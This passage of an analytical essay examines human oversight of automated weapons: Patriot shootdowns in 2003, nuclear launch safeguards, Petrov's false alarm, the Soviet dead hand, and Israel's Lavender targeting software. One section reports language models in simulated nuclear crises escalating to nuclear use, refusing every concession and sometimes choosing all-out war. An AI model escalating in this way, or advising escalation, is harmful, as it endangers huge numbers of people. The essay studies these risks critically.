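After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. By Hawley's account, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had the crews put their launchers on standby. The computer could then carry out almost all of an engagement, but no missile would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The standby setting resembles the key on an Aegis ship, and it should have put a human back in the loop.

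On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired.

The ballistic missile track was false, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it approaches a target and destroys the target by colliding with it. The seeker found a Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, and the interceptor hit the aircraft, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

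In Hawley's account the order to fire was an accident, but in the military's official summary it was deliberate. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports that, according to the summary, operators at two batteries and at the headquarters all mistook the jet for a missile. One battery reported it, and seconds later a battery nearer the front did too, which made everyone more confident. The headquarters then ordered the launch of two missiles.

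*Machine Failing* offers an explanation that fits parts of both accounts. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". In that case, agreement between the batteries was weak evidence of a missile, because interference between two radars can mislead both crews at once. IFF could not distinguish a ghost track from a real missile, because neither replies to an interrogation.

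Neither account gives how many seconds the headquarters had, but decisions about ballistic missiles leave very little time. Operators can abort a Patriot interceptor in flight, so there was one more chance to stop the engagement. An Army board thought the evidence had been good enough to justify an abort and recommended reprimanding the officer. Hawley called this hindsight, and Central Command, which ran the war, announced that it would not discipline anyone.

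### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

In the 30 days of fighting, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With so many friendly flights, even very accurate software will produce a troubling number of false alarms.

Suppose the software recognises every real missile but mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, a rate invented for illustration. Over 41,000 sorties, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. An operator with no other information should then expect almost a third of alarms to be false, even though the software classifies 99.99% of friendly sorties correctly.

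| Illustrative error rate per friendly sortie | False threats | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

During the war, Patriot batteries mistakenly fired on friendly aircraft in two of 11 engagements, or 18%, a proportion that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. (*Machine Failing* gives 25% because it counts the F-16 as a twelfth engagement.) Two jets in 41,000 sorties is roughly one in 20,000. That rate includes only errors that led to a launch, so if some of the radar locks on friendly jets came from the same kind of mistake, the software must have misclassified aircraft more often.

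Counting by sortie also understates the number of chances for error, because several of the coalition's roughly 60 batteries might track the same flight. The Defense Science Board estimated that possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so even very unlikely failures could bring down a jet. For example, an error rate of one in a million would produce, on average, two mistakes in two million observations.

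The same software would work much better in a war with more missiles and fewer friendly aircraft. If 40 missiles arrived while ten friendly aircraft were in the air, an error rate of one in 10,000 would almost never produce a false threat, and an operator who stopped to check each alarm would mostly be letting missiles through. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks require a largely automatic system, but it criticized the Army for operating the same way in Iraq, where a missile worth engaging came about once every three days.

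### Operators as monitors

The Army asked for a study of the crews after Major General Michael Vane, who commanded its air-defence centre, sent an email asking how to keep them vigilant. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the study, was not surprised by the shootdowns. He had written a paper in 1992 warning the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode, but it had no effect.

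Hawley argues that automation had changed the operators' job, but the Army had not changed how it prepared them. An operator who controls each engagement by hand has to keep track of what is flying where, and gets constant practice at it. Once the computer does this work, the operator watches it and steps in when it is wrong. This is harder than it sounds, because the operator must stay alert for hours while nothing happens, notice when a symbol that looks certain is wrong, and then rebuild an understanding of the whole situation in under a minute. That requires knowing how the software classifies objects and which situations cause it to make mistakes.

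Patriot training taught crews almost nothing about recognising false alarms. An Army board criticised it for drilling fixed procedures instead of critical thinking, and the Army counted a crew as ready once it could perform the drills. After the 1991 war, the Army had also shortened training and staffed the crews with less experienced soldiers. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot crew were fully trained, but that their instruction had concentrated on recognising generic threats when they also needed practice at recognising false alarms. Crews who train only with real missiles on the screen have no reason to suspect that a third of their alarms might be false.

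Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. The Pentagon's requirement of "positive human control" did little to prevent this. Nobody had clearly defined it, and in his experience people considered it met if a person was at the console.

*Machine Failing* places more of the blame on how the Army bought the software. Raytheon, the main contractor, finished most of the design before soldiers tested it, and by then fundamental changes were too expensive. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet nobody corrected the fault or told trainees about it. The study argues that more experienced operators probably could not have reduced the danger much, because the IFF failures left them so little time and information. This argument seems too pessimistic about the Tornado, because the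 Patriot crew could have held fire for a few more seconds and the computer would probably have corrected itself. The argument is more convincing for the F/A-18, where several people looked at the same false track.

Hawley was judging events that he had predicted, which gives him a stake in the explanation. But the Defense Science Board also called for more operator control, and Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* notes that the board's report reinforced the laboratory's recommendations on control and crew expertise. Hawley goes further than the board in saying that he is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would consist of, and that it may be unreasonable to ask anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right, longer courses would help but would not be enough, and designers would need to give the operator fewer decisions of this kind.

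### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get authorisation, so Hawley thinks the order removed Patriot from combat. The batteries did not fire again in that war, and so shot down no more friendly aircraft. Luckily, no more missiles came, so nobody learned whether the rule would have led to deaths on the ground. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

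Later the Army added more oversight of firing decisions, upgraded the software and adjusted the displays. It also began training operators on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. However, the courses did not get much longer, and soldiers still moved on to other posts before they became truly proficient.

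Some of the remedies concerned the aircraft. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning jets and a proper fix for Mode 4, which had been known from exercises for years to perform poorly. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. A working warning might have saved the Tornado, because the crew could have followed the procedures for aircraft without IFF if they had known theirs had failed.

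There is little evidence that the changes made Patriot crews better at catching errors. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested new software, particularly when a test departed from its script and operators met situations they hadn't trained for, which is when a human supervisor is supposed to be useful. The Army could have measured any improvement by showing crews a realistic mixture of missiles, friendly jets and false tracks before and after the new training, and counting both the mistaken shots and the missed missiles, but Hawley cites no such comparison.

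### The missiles Patriot stopped

Patriot's defenders can point out that it did the job the Army sent it to do. Its batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A military spokesperson told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*) that the batteries did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where those missiles were going to land.

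A single missile can kill far more people than the batteries killed by mistake. In 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Patriot had failed to intercept it because a timing error in the software had grown while the computer ran for a long period without a restart. In 2003 commanders also feared that Iraq's missiles might carry chemical warheads. If their only options had been the automatic system as it was or no Patriot at all, keeping it would have been reasonable.

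But narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles, loaded Mode 1 codes or a working radio could have saved the Tornado without affecting the defence against ballistic missiles. The trade-off was harder for the F/A-18, because the false track appeared in the function that was stopping real missiles, and a longer pause to check might one day let a real one through. Even so, ensuring that the officer at headquarters knew the effect of "ready" would have involved no trade-off. The interceptions justify automating the defence against ballistic missiles, but they provide little support for the other arrangements that went with it.

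### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis because the two systems have similar automatic functions but the Army and Navy use them very differently. The Army made automatic engagement the default and taught crews to trust it. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify an aircraft, and they could do so manually even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. Navy training material also warned that the equipment could fail.

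An Aegis captain also approves the ship's own firing rules. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could fire in self-defence without asking anyone, but other people had set the classification criteria in its computer, without accounting for which missiles Iraq had. The crew was therefore responsible for a decision even though others had already made the most important part of it. It could reach its headquarters, which could have told it about returning jets, only through a radio relay.

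The Navy's habits look safer, but Kahn and colleagues have no accident rates for the two services. Such rates would be hard to compare anyway, because a ship in peacetime and a battery with many returning bombers overhead have different numbers of opportunities for error. The study also treats the Vincennes as a warning against trusting the computer too little.

Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that tells sailors that IFF may be malfunctioning and that they should get other aircraft to look at the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Patriot crew drew the same conclusion about the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues published their comparison in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg shot down the Super Hornet.

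## Nuclear forces: keeping launch authority with people

A Patriot crew that fires by mistake may kill two airmen, while a mistaken nuclear launch could start a war that kills millions. But a country that waits too long to answer a real attack may lose the missiles it meant to answer with. Governments have mostly dealt with this by automating the work around a launch and leaving the launch decision to people. Early warning, targeting and the transmission of orders have used automation for decades, according to Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*

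### Always and never

Nuclear forces must always be able to launch when they receive a proper order, and must never launch without one. Horowitz and colleagues call this the "always-never dilemma" and cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who considers it effectively impossible to meet both requirements. Any device that can block an unauthorised launch can also block an authorised one if it breaks.

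In June 1950 Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, secretly chose "always". He arranged with the general who commanded the base storing his bombs that his command could take the bombs if a nuclear attack cut it off from the president and the alternate headquarters. A strike on Washington could no longer disarm the bombers, but a general would be judging whether an attack had cut off the command.

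Authentication of the order, by contrast, errs towards not launching. An American president proves his identity with codes on a card he carries, the Pentagon's command centre sends a coded message, and launch crews compare it with codes in their own safe. An impostor can't produce a valid order, but if the president is dead or the message arrives garbled, the crews don't launch. Successors to the president and airborne command posts reduce the risk that no valid order gets through, but each additional person who can send a valid order is another possible source of a false one.

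The two-person rule requires two people to act together at critical steps, such as turning two launch keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both. Suppose that one officer in 1,000 would turn a key without an order, and that one in 100 would fail to turn it when ordered. If the officers act independently, requiring both keys cuts the chance of an unauthorised launch to one in a million, but doubles the chance that an authorised launch fails, to about one in fifty. Letting other crews launch the same missiles offsets some of that increase.

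Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent anyone, including a thief, from arming a weapon without the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft. A locked weapon can be used in a war only if the code reaches it. Because a submarine may be out of contact when it needs the code, the US Navy for decades left such locks off its submarine missiles and relied on the crew's procedures instead. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had for years set the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that a missing code could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

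All these safeguards test whether an order is genuine. If a president believes a false alarm and orders a launch, the order will pass every one of them, and under American procedure no other official has to agree.

### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Automated warning software alerts people to incoming missiles, and automated launch software fires missiles in response. The warning software can be wrong without killing anyone if somebody catches the error in time.

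A missile fired from the United States takes about half an hour to reach Russia. Detecting it, briefing the leadership, transmitting an order and getting missiles out of their silos use up much of that time, leaving a leader perhaps ten minutes to decide. That is far longer than the captain of an Aegis ship gets, though the decision is much graver. The deadline applies only to a leader who wants to launch before the enemy's warheads land. A country whose submarines would survive the attack can wait to see whether any warheads detonate.

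Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported five American missile launches. Weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was responsible for alerting the leadership. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch", and the system rated its confidence "highest". As Horowitz and colleagues recount, Petrov described "a funny feeling in my gut", put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the false alarm.

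Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He had trained as an engineer and knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. Patriot crews in 2003 lacked that kind of knowledge. Waiting also carried little risk, because ground radars would pick up a real attack some minutes later and five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal.

His estimate of 50/50 was probably too high. Suppose the chance of an American surprise attack on any given night was one in 100,000, and the system never missed an attack but raised a false alarm once in 1,000 nights. Then only about one alarm in 100 would be real. These numbers are invented, but the effect is the same as with Patriot's false alarms. Every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false.

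It is less certain that Petrov prevented a war. He could not launch anything, and the officers and leaders above him might also have doubted the report or waited for radar confirmation. His reasoning about the number of missiles also would not have worked in every false alarm. In November 1979, a training scenario loaded into American warning computers displayed a full-scale Soviet attack. Officers dismissed it after checking the satellites and radars directly and finding nothing.

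Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) worry in *Out of the Loop Again* that the next person in Petrov's position may trust the machine without question. Better software could make this more likely, since an officer who has seen a hundred correct reports has less reason to doubt the next one.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also worked on automating retaliation. Its system, Perimeter, often nicknamed the "dead hand", was meant to ensure a counterattack even if an American first strike had killed the leadership. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from interviews with former Soviet officers, and their accounts differ.

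In the accounts that Horowitz and colleagues draw on, the Soviet leadership would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. A network of sensors then looked for the light, radiation, ground shock and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff, the military's central command. The accounts also include a waiting period of 15 minutes to an hour, during which someone could order a halt.

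Accounts differ mainly on what happened next. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew would launch command rockets if the leaders had given permission beforehand, contact with them had been lost, and the sensors had detected explosions. As they flew over the country, these rockets would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Other former officials described a trigger that needed no crew, while still others said the leadership had considered such a design and rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still on duty, but did not make clear how much of it is automatic.

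If Yarynich was right, Perimeter had a human in the loop, acting on authorisation the leadership had given in advance. A nuclear crew that hears nothing from its leaders normally does nothing, but under Perimeter that silence was one of the conditions for launching. The crew might have refused, but they would have been underground, out of contact with their leaders, with instruments indicating nuclear explosions. It is hard to see what information could have led them to doubt the machine.

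### Whether automation steadies or unsettles deterrence

The case for a system like Perimeter is that it discourages a surprise strike and gives the defender's leaders more time. Suppose an attacker thinks that a surprise strike on the enemy's capital has an 80% chance of preventing retaliation. If the defender has an automatic system that works nine times in ten when the leaders are dead, that chance falls to 8%, and the strike no longer looks worth trying. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die can also wait out a doubtful alarm instead of launching on it.

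But Perimeter could deter an attacker only if the attacker knew about it, and the Soviet Union kept it secret. The secrecy makes more sense if the system was meant to calm Soviet leaders than if it was meant to deter American ones.

Automation can also make a threat more believable, because an enemy may doubt that a president would order a nuclear strike but cannot expect a machine to hesitate. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automated threats may have this advantage. But the advantage can help aggressors as well as defenders. Schwartz and Horowitz theorise that a state could seize territory and use an automated nuclear threat to deter others from retaking it.

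Horowitz and colleagues argue that the states most tempted to automate are those that fear losing their ability to retaliate. A state with submarines safely at sea has little to gain from handing the launch decision to a machine, while a state with a few vulnerable missiles may accept a higher risk of accident. Better AI could increase that fear even if nobody connects it to a nuclear weapon. For example, if an enemy's software gets better at finding mobile launchers, a state that relies on them has more reason to keep them ready to launch quickly, despite the added risk.

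They also doubt that the software could be trusted in the situation a state would build it for. Rule-based programs often do badly in circumstances their designers did not foresee, and neural networks can be confidently wrong when fed deceptive data. Automated systems also leave little time to stop an error from spreading. *Out of the Loop Again* gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

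The argument for the dead hand depends on how likely a decapitating strike would be without it and how likely the system is to launch by mistake, and nobody knows either probability. If the system had a one in 1,000 chance of a false launch in each crisis in which leaders switched it on, the risk over ten crises would be about 1%. That risk could be worth accepting for a country likely to be attacked, but not for one whose enemies already believe it would retaliate.

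Horowitz and colleagues accept some nuclear automation, which they think could process information faster, pass on orders more reliably and give leaders more time. Most of their evidence comes from accidents outside the nuclear field, including the Patriot shootdowns, so it shows how automated systems can fail but not how often a nuclear one would. Still, the case for faster warning gives little support to automatic launch, because faster warning can give a person more time to think, while automatic launch removes that person from the decision.

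### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Recent experiments have tested how language models act as national leaders in a nuclear crisis. Payne, a scholar at King's College London, had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself. In each of the 329 turns, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice in advance.

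The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

| Share of appearances in which the model reached each level | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 64% | 86% | 79% |
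| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes or higher | 36% | 64% | 29% |
| All-out nuclear war | 14% | 0% | 7% |

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. This figure may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons, because the scale places threatening strategic strikes above using tactical weapons. A model that made the threat without firing any weapon would seem to count as having reached the tactical level too.

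No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. In games without one, it lost all four games against other models, and its highest move in the median game was only nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight and typically went as far as threatening strategic strikes. Tests without a deadline would have made it look cautious. Payne suspects that its training taught it restraint that gives way under enough pressure, but he had no access to the training and cannot rule out other explanations.

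GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war. In his main text, Payne attributes both cases to the simulated accidents, which escalated its already extreme moves, but in some footnotes he describes the model as choosing all-out war itself. Gemini chose it deliberately once, on the fourth turn.

The results are weak evidence about what a model would do in a real crisis. There were only 21 games, and deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may have caused some of the change, as Payne acknowledges. The prompts also encouraged boldness. One leader's profile was risk-tolerant, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. No people played the same games, so it is unclear how much of the aggression came from the models and how much from the rules. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

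Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare language models with people. By Payne's account, the models in their US-China crisis scenario were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Rivera and colleagues (2024) also found, in simpler scenarios, that several models tended to escalate.

Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The experiments matter more for models that advise people. A staff officer who asked one of these models for a recommendation might get a well-argued case for escalation that included no concession, and might get a different answer if the question mentioned a deadline.

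### Current commitments

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political understanding, not a treaty, and it doesn't define control, provide for inspections or bind Russia.

Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 puts a similar policy into statute. Under it, AI use should not undermine nuclear safeguards, the authentication of orders, or the principle that carrying out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The section's title calls it a "sense of Congress", so it is better read as a statement of policy than an enforceable ban.

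The Trump administration has kept the commitment. In October 2025 an American diplomat said the United States would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use, as it had pledged alongside Britain and France. In February 2026 a senior defence official made a narrower promise, to keep a human in the loop on decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons, and said no policy of giving that decision to AI was under consideration.

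The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027, which also contains rules for conventional autonomous weapons, would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill does not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

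The prohibition is not yet law. A vote to begin debate on the bill failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July 2026, for reasons that seem to have had little to do with AI. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, cited military action involving Iran and the bill's cost, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By mid-November the Senate had still not taken up the bill, but House and Senate staff were negotiating a compromise, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). In early December the talks were close to ending, and party leaders were reportedly considering combining the bill with a government funding measure, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. The nuclear clause will become law this year only if the negotiators keep it and both chambers pass the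 compromise bill, which expires if it is not enacted by 3 January 2027.

### When AI shapes the warning

A president could comply with the Senate's clause while relying on AI for almost everything he knew about an attack. Software might combine the satellite and radar data, estimate the probability that missiles were coming, predict their targets and rank the possible responses. The president would still decide, but if the software had mistaken sunlight for missiles, he would be deciding how to respond to an attack that was not happening.

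Combining the data could also remove the check that worked in 1979. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, while ground radars detect the missile itself, so one fault is unlikely to affect both. If software merges their readings into a single score, an officer may see "94%" without learning that the radars have found nothing. Designers can avoid this by showing each sensor's report separately and making any disagreement obvious.

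The score would also be hard to verify. No country has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train and test software on simulations, missile tests and their own assumptions about how an enemy would attack. A model may perform very well on all of these and still misread an unusual event.

The American promise about actions critical to "informing" the president goes further than the Senate's clause because it covers warning as well as launch. But it doesn't specify what the human in the loop must be able to see or do, so an officer who only forwards the software's assessment could satisfy it. Petrov knew that his satellites were unreliable, could expect the radars to report soon, and could tell his superiors that the alarm was false. An officer without that knowledge, a second source or the authority to disagree would have little chance of stopping the same mistake.

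## Approving machine-generated targets in Gaza

Israel started bombing Gaza after an attack led by Hamas on 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used software to help find people and buildings to strike. The software did not fire weapons itself, so there was a human in the loop. An Israeli intelligence officer who approved targets in late 2023 said he handled dozens of names a day, whereas an officer watching for nuclear missiles may never see a real one.

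Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings as targets, while Lavender deals with people. A third program, Where's Daddy?, signalled when a person had come home. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the news site Local Call. Its sources are six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and used AI to find targets. The IDF rejects much of their account.

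According to these officers, the army needed Lavender because its policy had changed. In earlier wars it bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior, and officers could investigate each one because the list had a few dozen names. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing this way. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it turned to software to find them.

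### One man, from data to strike

Suppose a civil defence worker in Gaza City who has never fought uses a phone that once belonged to a Hamas member. The worker is invented, but each step below follows the officers' account.

Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to find people who resemble known militants. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, gave examples of traits such a system could use, such as frequent changes of phone or address and membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant. The book doesn't name Lavender, which may use different traits. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls these traits proxy features. Being in such a group doesn't make someone a lawful target, but it may make it more likely that they belong to Hamas. A soldier's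 uniform is also a proxy, though usually a much more reliable one.

Lavender gives almost every resident a score from 1 to 100. The civil defence worker gets 84, partly because of the phone. The training data may also have raised his score. One source said that the developers had included civil defence workers among the "Hamas operatives" used to train Lavender. The threshold that day is 80, so Lavender flags him.

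An officer then spends about 20 seconds checking that the target is a man, for instance by listening to the target's voice. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, have no women. The check would catch the mistake if a man's wife now had his phone, but it cannot reveal that a male target is a civilian.

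Next, an officer enters the target into Where's Daddy?, which sends an alert when the target gets home. Other software estimates how many civilians are in the house. If the estimate is within the limit for a junior militant, the army can bomb the house. To save its more expensive guided bombs, the army usually used unguided bombs on junior targets, which could bring down the whole building.

The aircraft may not arrive for hours. One officer told +972 Magazine about a target who was at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were inside. The army had also stopped checking whom its strikes on junior targets killed. If it bombed the civil defence worker's house, it would probably never learn of the mistake, and so could not use it to correct its estimate of Lavender's accuracy.

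### The IDF's account

The IDF answered some of the claims in April 2024, in a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF (2024) published its own description of the systems that June and updated it in October 2026.

| Step | +972 Magazine's sources | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Finding suspects | Lavender scores people and flags those above a threshold | Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and inclusion in it is not enough to make anyone a target |
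| Human review | About 20 seconds, to check that the target is a man | An analyst examines the intelligence independently, and an authorised officer must approve the result |
| Civilian deaths | A fixed limit for every junior militant | An individual assessment for each strike |
| Weapon | Unguided bombs for junior militants | Mostly guided munitions, with aircraft systems to aim the unguided ones |

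Much of the IDF's account describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. Both could be true if officers ignored the procedures. But the officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army gave them permission to rely on Lavender. If so, someone with authority had set the procedures aside.

The accounts also conflict over what the software does. The IDF told The Guardian that it used no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. But +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that rated people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he stressed that people made the final decisions. He may have been describing an earlier system, since he said the army had used it in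 2021 and the magazine's sources said Lavender was developed for the current war. Still, the lecture is good evidence that the IDF had scored people in this way, because a serving officer gave it before the controversy began.

The officers' account has weaknesses too. One said mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others said general approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war. It is also unclear how many people the army attacked out of those Lavender flagged, so multiplying the number of names by the error rate does not show how many people died by mistake.

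An intelligence official later told The Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the software. The IDF told the newspaper that its tools had reduced harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems. Both sides agree that Lavender and Gospel exist, that analysts used them in targeting and that a person approved each target, but they disagree about how much that person checked.

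### What the threshold decides

Four of the officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender had flagged as many as 37,000 people, but the total depended on the threshold. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said the officers were under constant pressure to find more targets, and that they attacked at a lower threshold on days when they had too few.

The reported error rate of about 10% came from a manual check of several hundred randomly chosen names. The army authorised general use of the system after this check. The check measured whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil administration, so it may have counted some civilians as correct results. The figure also applied only to the threshold in use at the time.

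Suppose a system scores a population that includes 30,000 militants. These numbers are invented:

| Threshold | People flagged | Militants among them | Civilians among them | Error rate | Militants missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 12,000 |
| 80 | 32,000 | 24,000 | 8,000 | 25% | 6,000 |
| 70 | 50,000 | 27,000 | 23,000 | 46% | 3,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 increases the number of targets by 60% but quadruples the number of errors. Half of the 12,000 people it adds are civilians. An officer who had heard that the system was right nine times in ten would greatly overestimate the chance that a man who scored 84 is a militant, which is no better than 50%.

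If one in ten of the civilians on the longer list were women, the 20-second check would remove 800 errors. Raising the threshold back to 90 would remove 6,000 errors, but would also leave 6,000 more militants off the list. Whoever chooses between 80 and 90 affects far more lives than an officer who can only reject one name at a time. The threshold is a form of advance authorisation, like an Aegis doctrine statement. A captain can read the conditions in a doctrine statement, but a score of 80 combines traits that may be too numerous for anyone to review.

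+972 Magazine does not identify who set the threshold each day. Officers well down the hierarchy apparently made some decisions about whole groups of people. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought it had been a serious decision to make alone.

B. defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said the machine "did it coldly". This is a reasonable argument for using software to compare suspects, since grief and anger can distort judgement. But the people choosing the threshold were under the same strain, and changing it to meet demands for more targets could affect thousands of names at once.

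### Limits on civilian deaths

The army also had to decide how many civilians it could kill to reach each target. Two officers said that in the first weeks the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after a week, then rose again. At five, B. said, attacks were difficult because a family at home could exceed the limit. For a battalion or brigade commander, the army sometimes authorised more than 100 deaths. One source put the figure at about 300 for the strike that killed Ayman Nofal, commander of Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a later investigation based on accounts from 15 officers, also reports that the army authorised killing "triple-digit numbers" of civilians to reach senior commanders.

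Across 1,000 strikes, a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike permits up to 15,000 deaths, and a limit of five permits up to 5,000. Actual deaths could be lower, because many houses would hold fewer people, or higher if the estimates were wrong.

The estimates were probably too low. The officers told +972 Magazine that the software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have left. If half had left, a house of ten people counted as five. But families tend to leave together, so perhaps half the houses would be empty and the rest would still hold ten people. The army was bombing houses when a resident had just come home, so it would mostly hit the occupied ones. Even if the figure for the neighbourhood was correct, the software would count only about half the people in these houses, and a limit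 of five would permit a strike on ten. Some houses also held more than their usual residents. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

American forces have also used numerical limits. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the war against Islamic State, said that the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero and that he needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. Under that system, someone more senior had to judge any strike expected to exceed a low limit. A limit of 15 or 20 for every junior militant instead lets officers approve most strikes without asking anyone.

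An army could adopt the same limit without any AI. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza*, a survey of expert responses, therefore calls for more attention to whether decision-support systems specifically interfered with precautions and added to civilian harm. Lavender may have contributed most directly by supplying enough names for the army to apply the limit thousands of times.

### Distinction, precautions and proportionality

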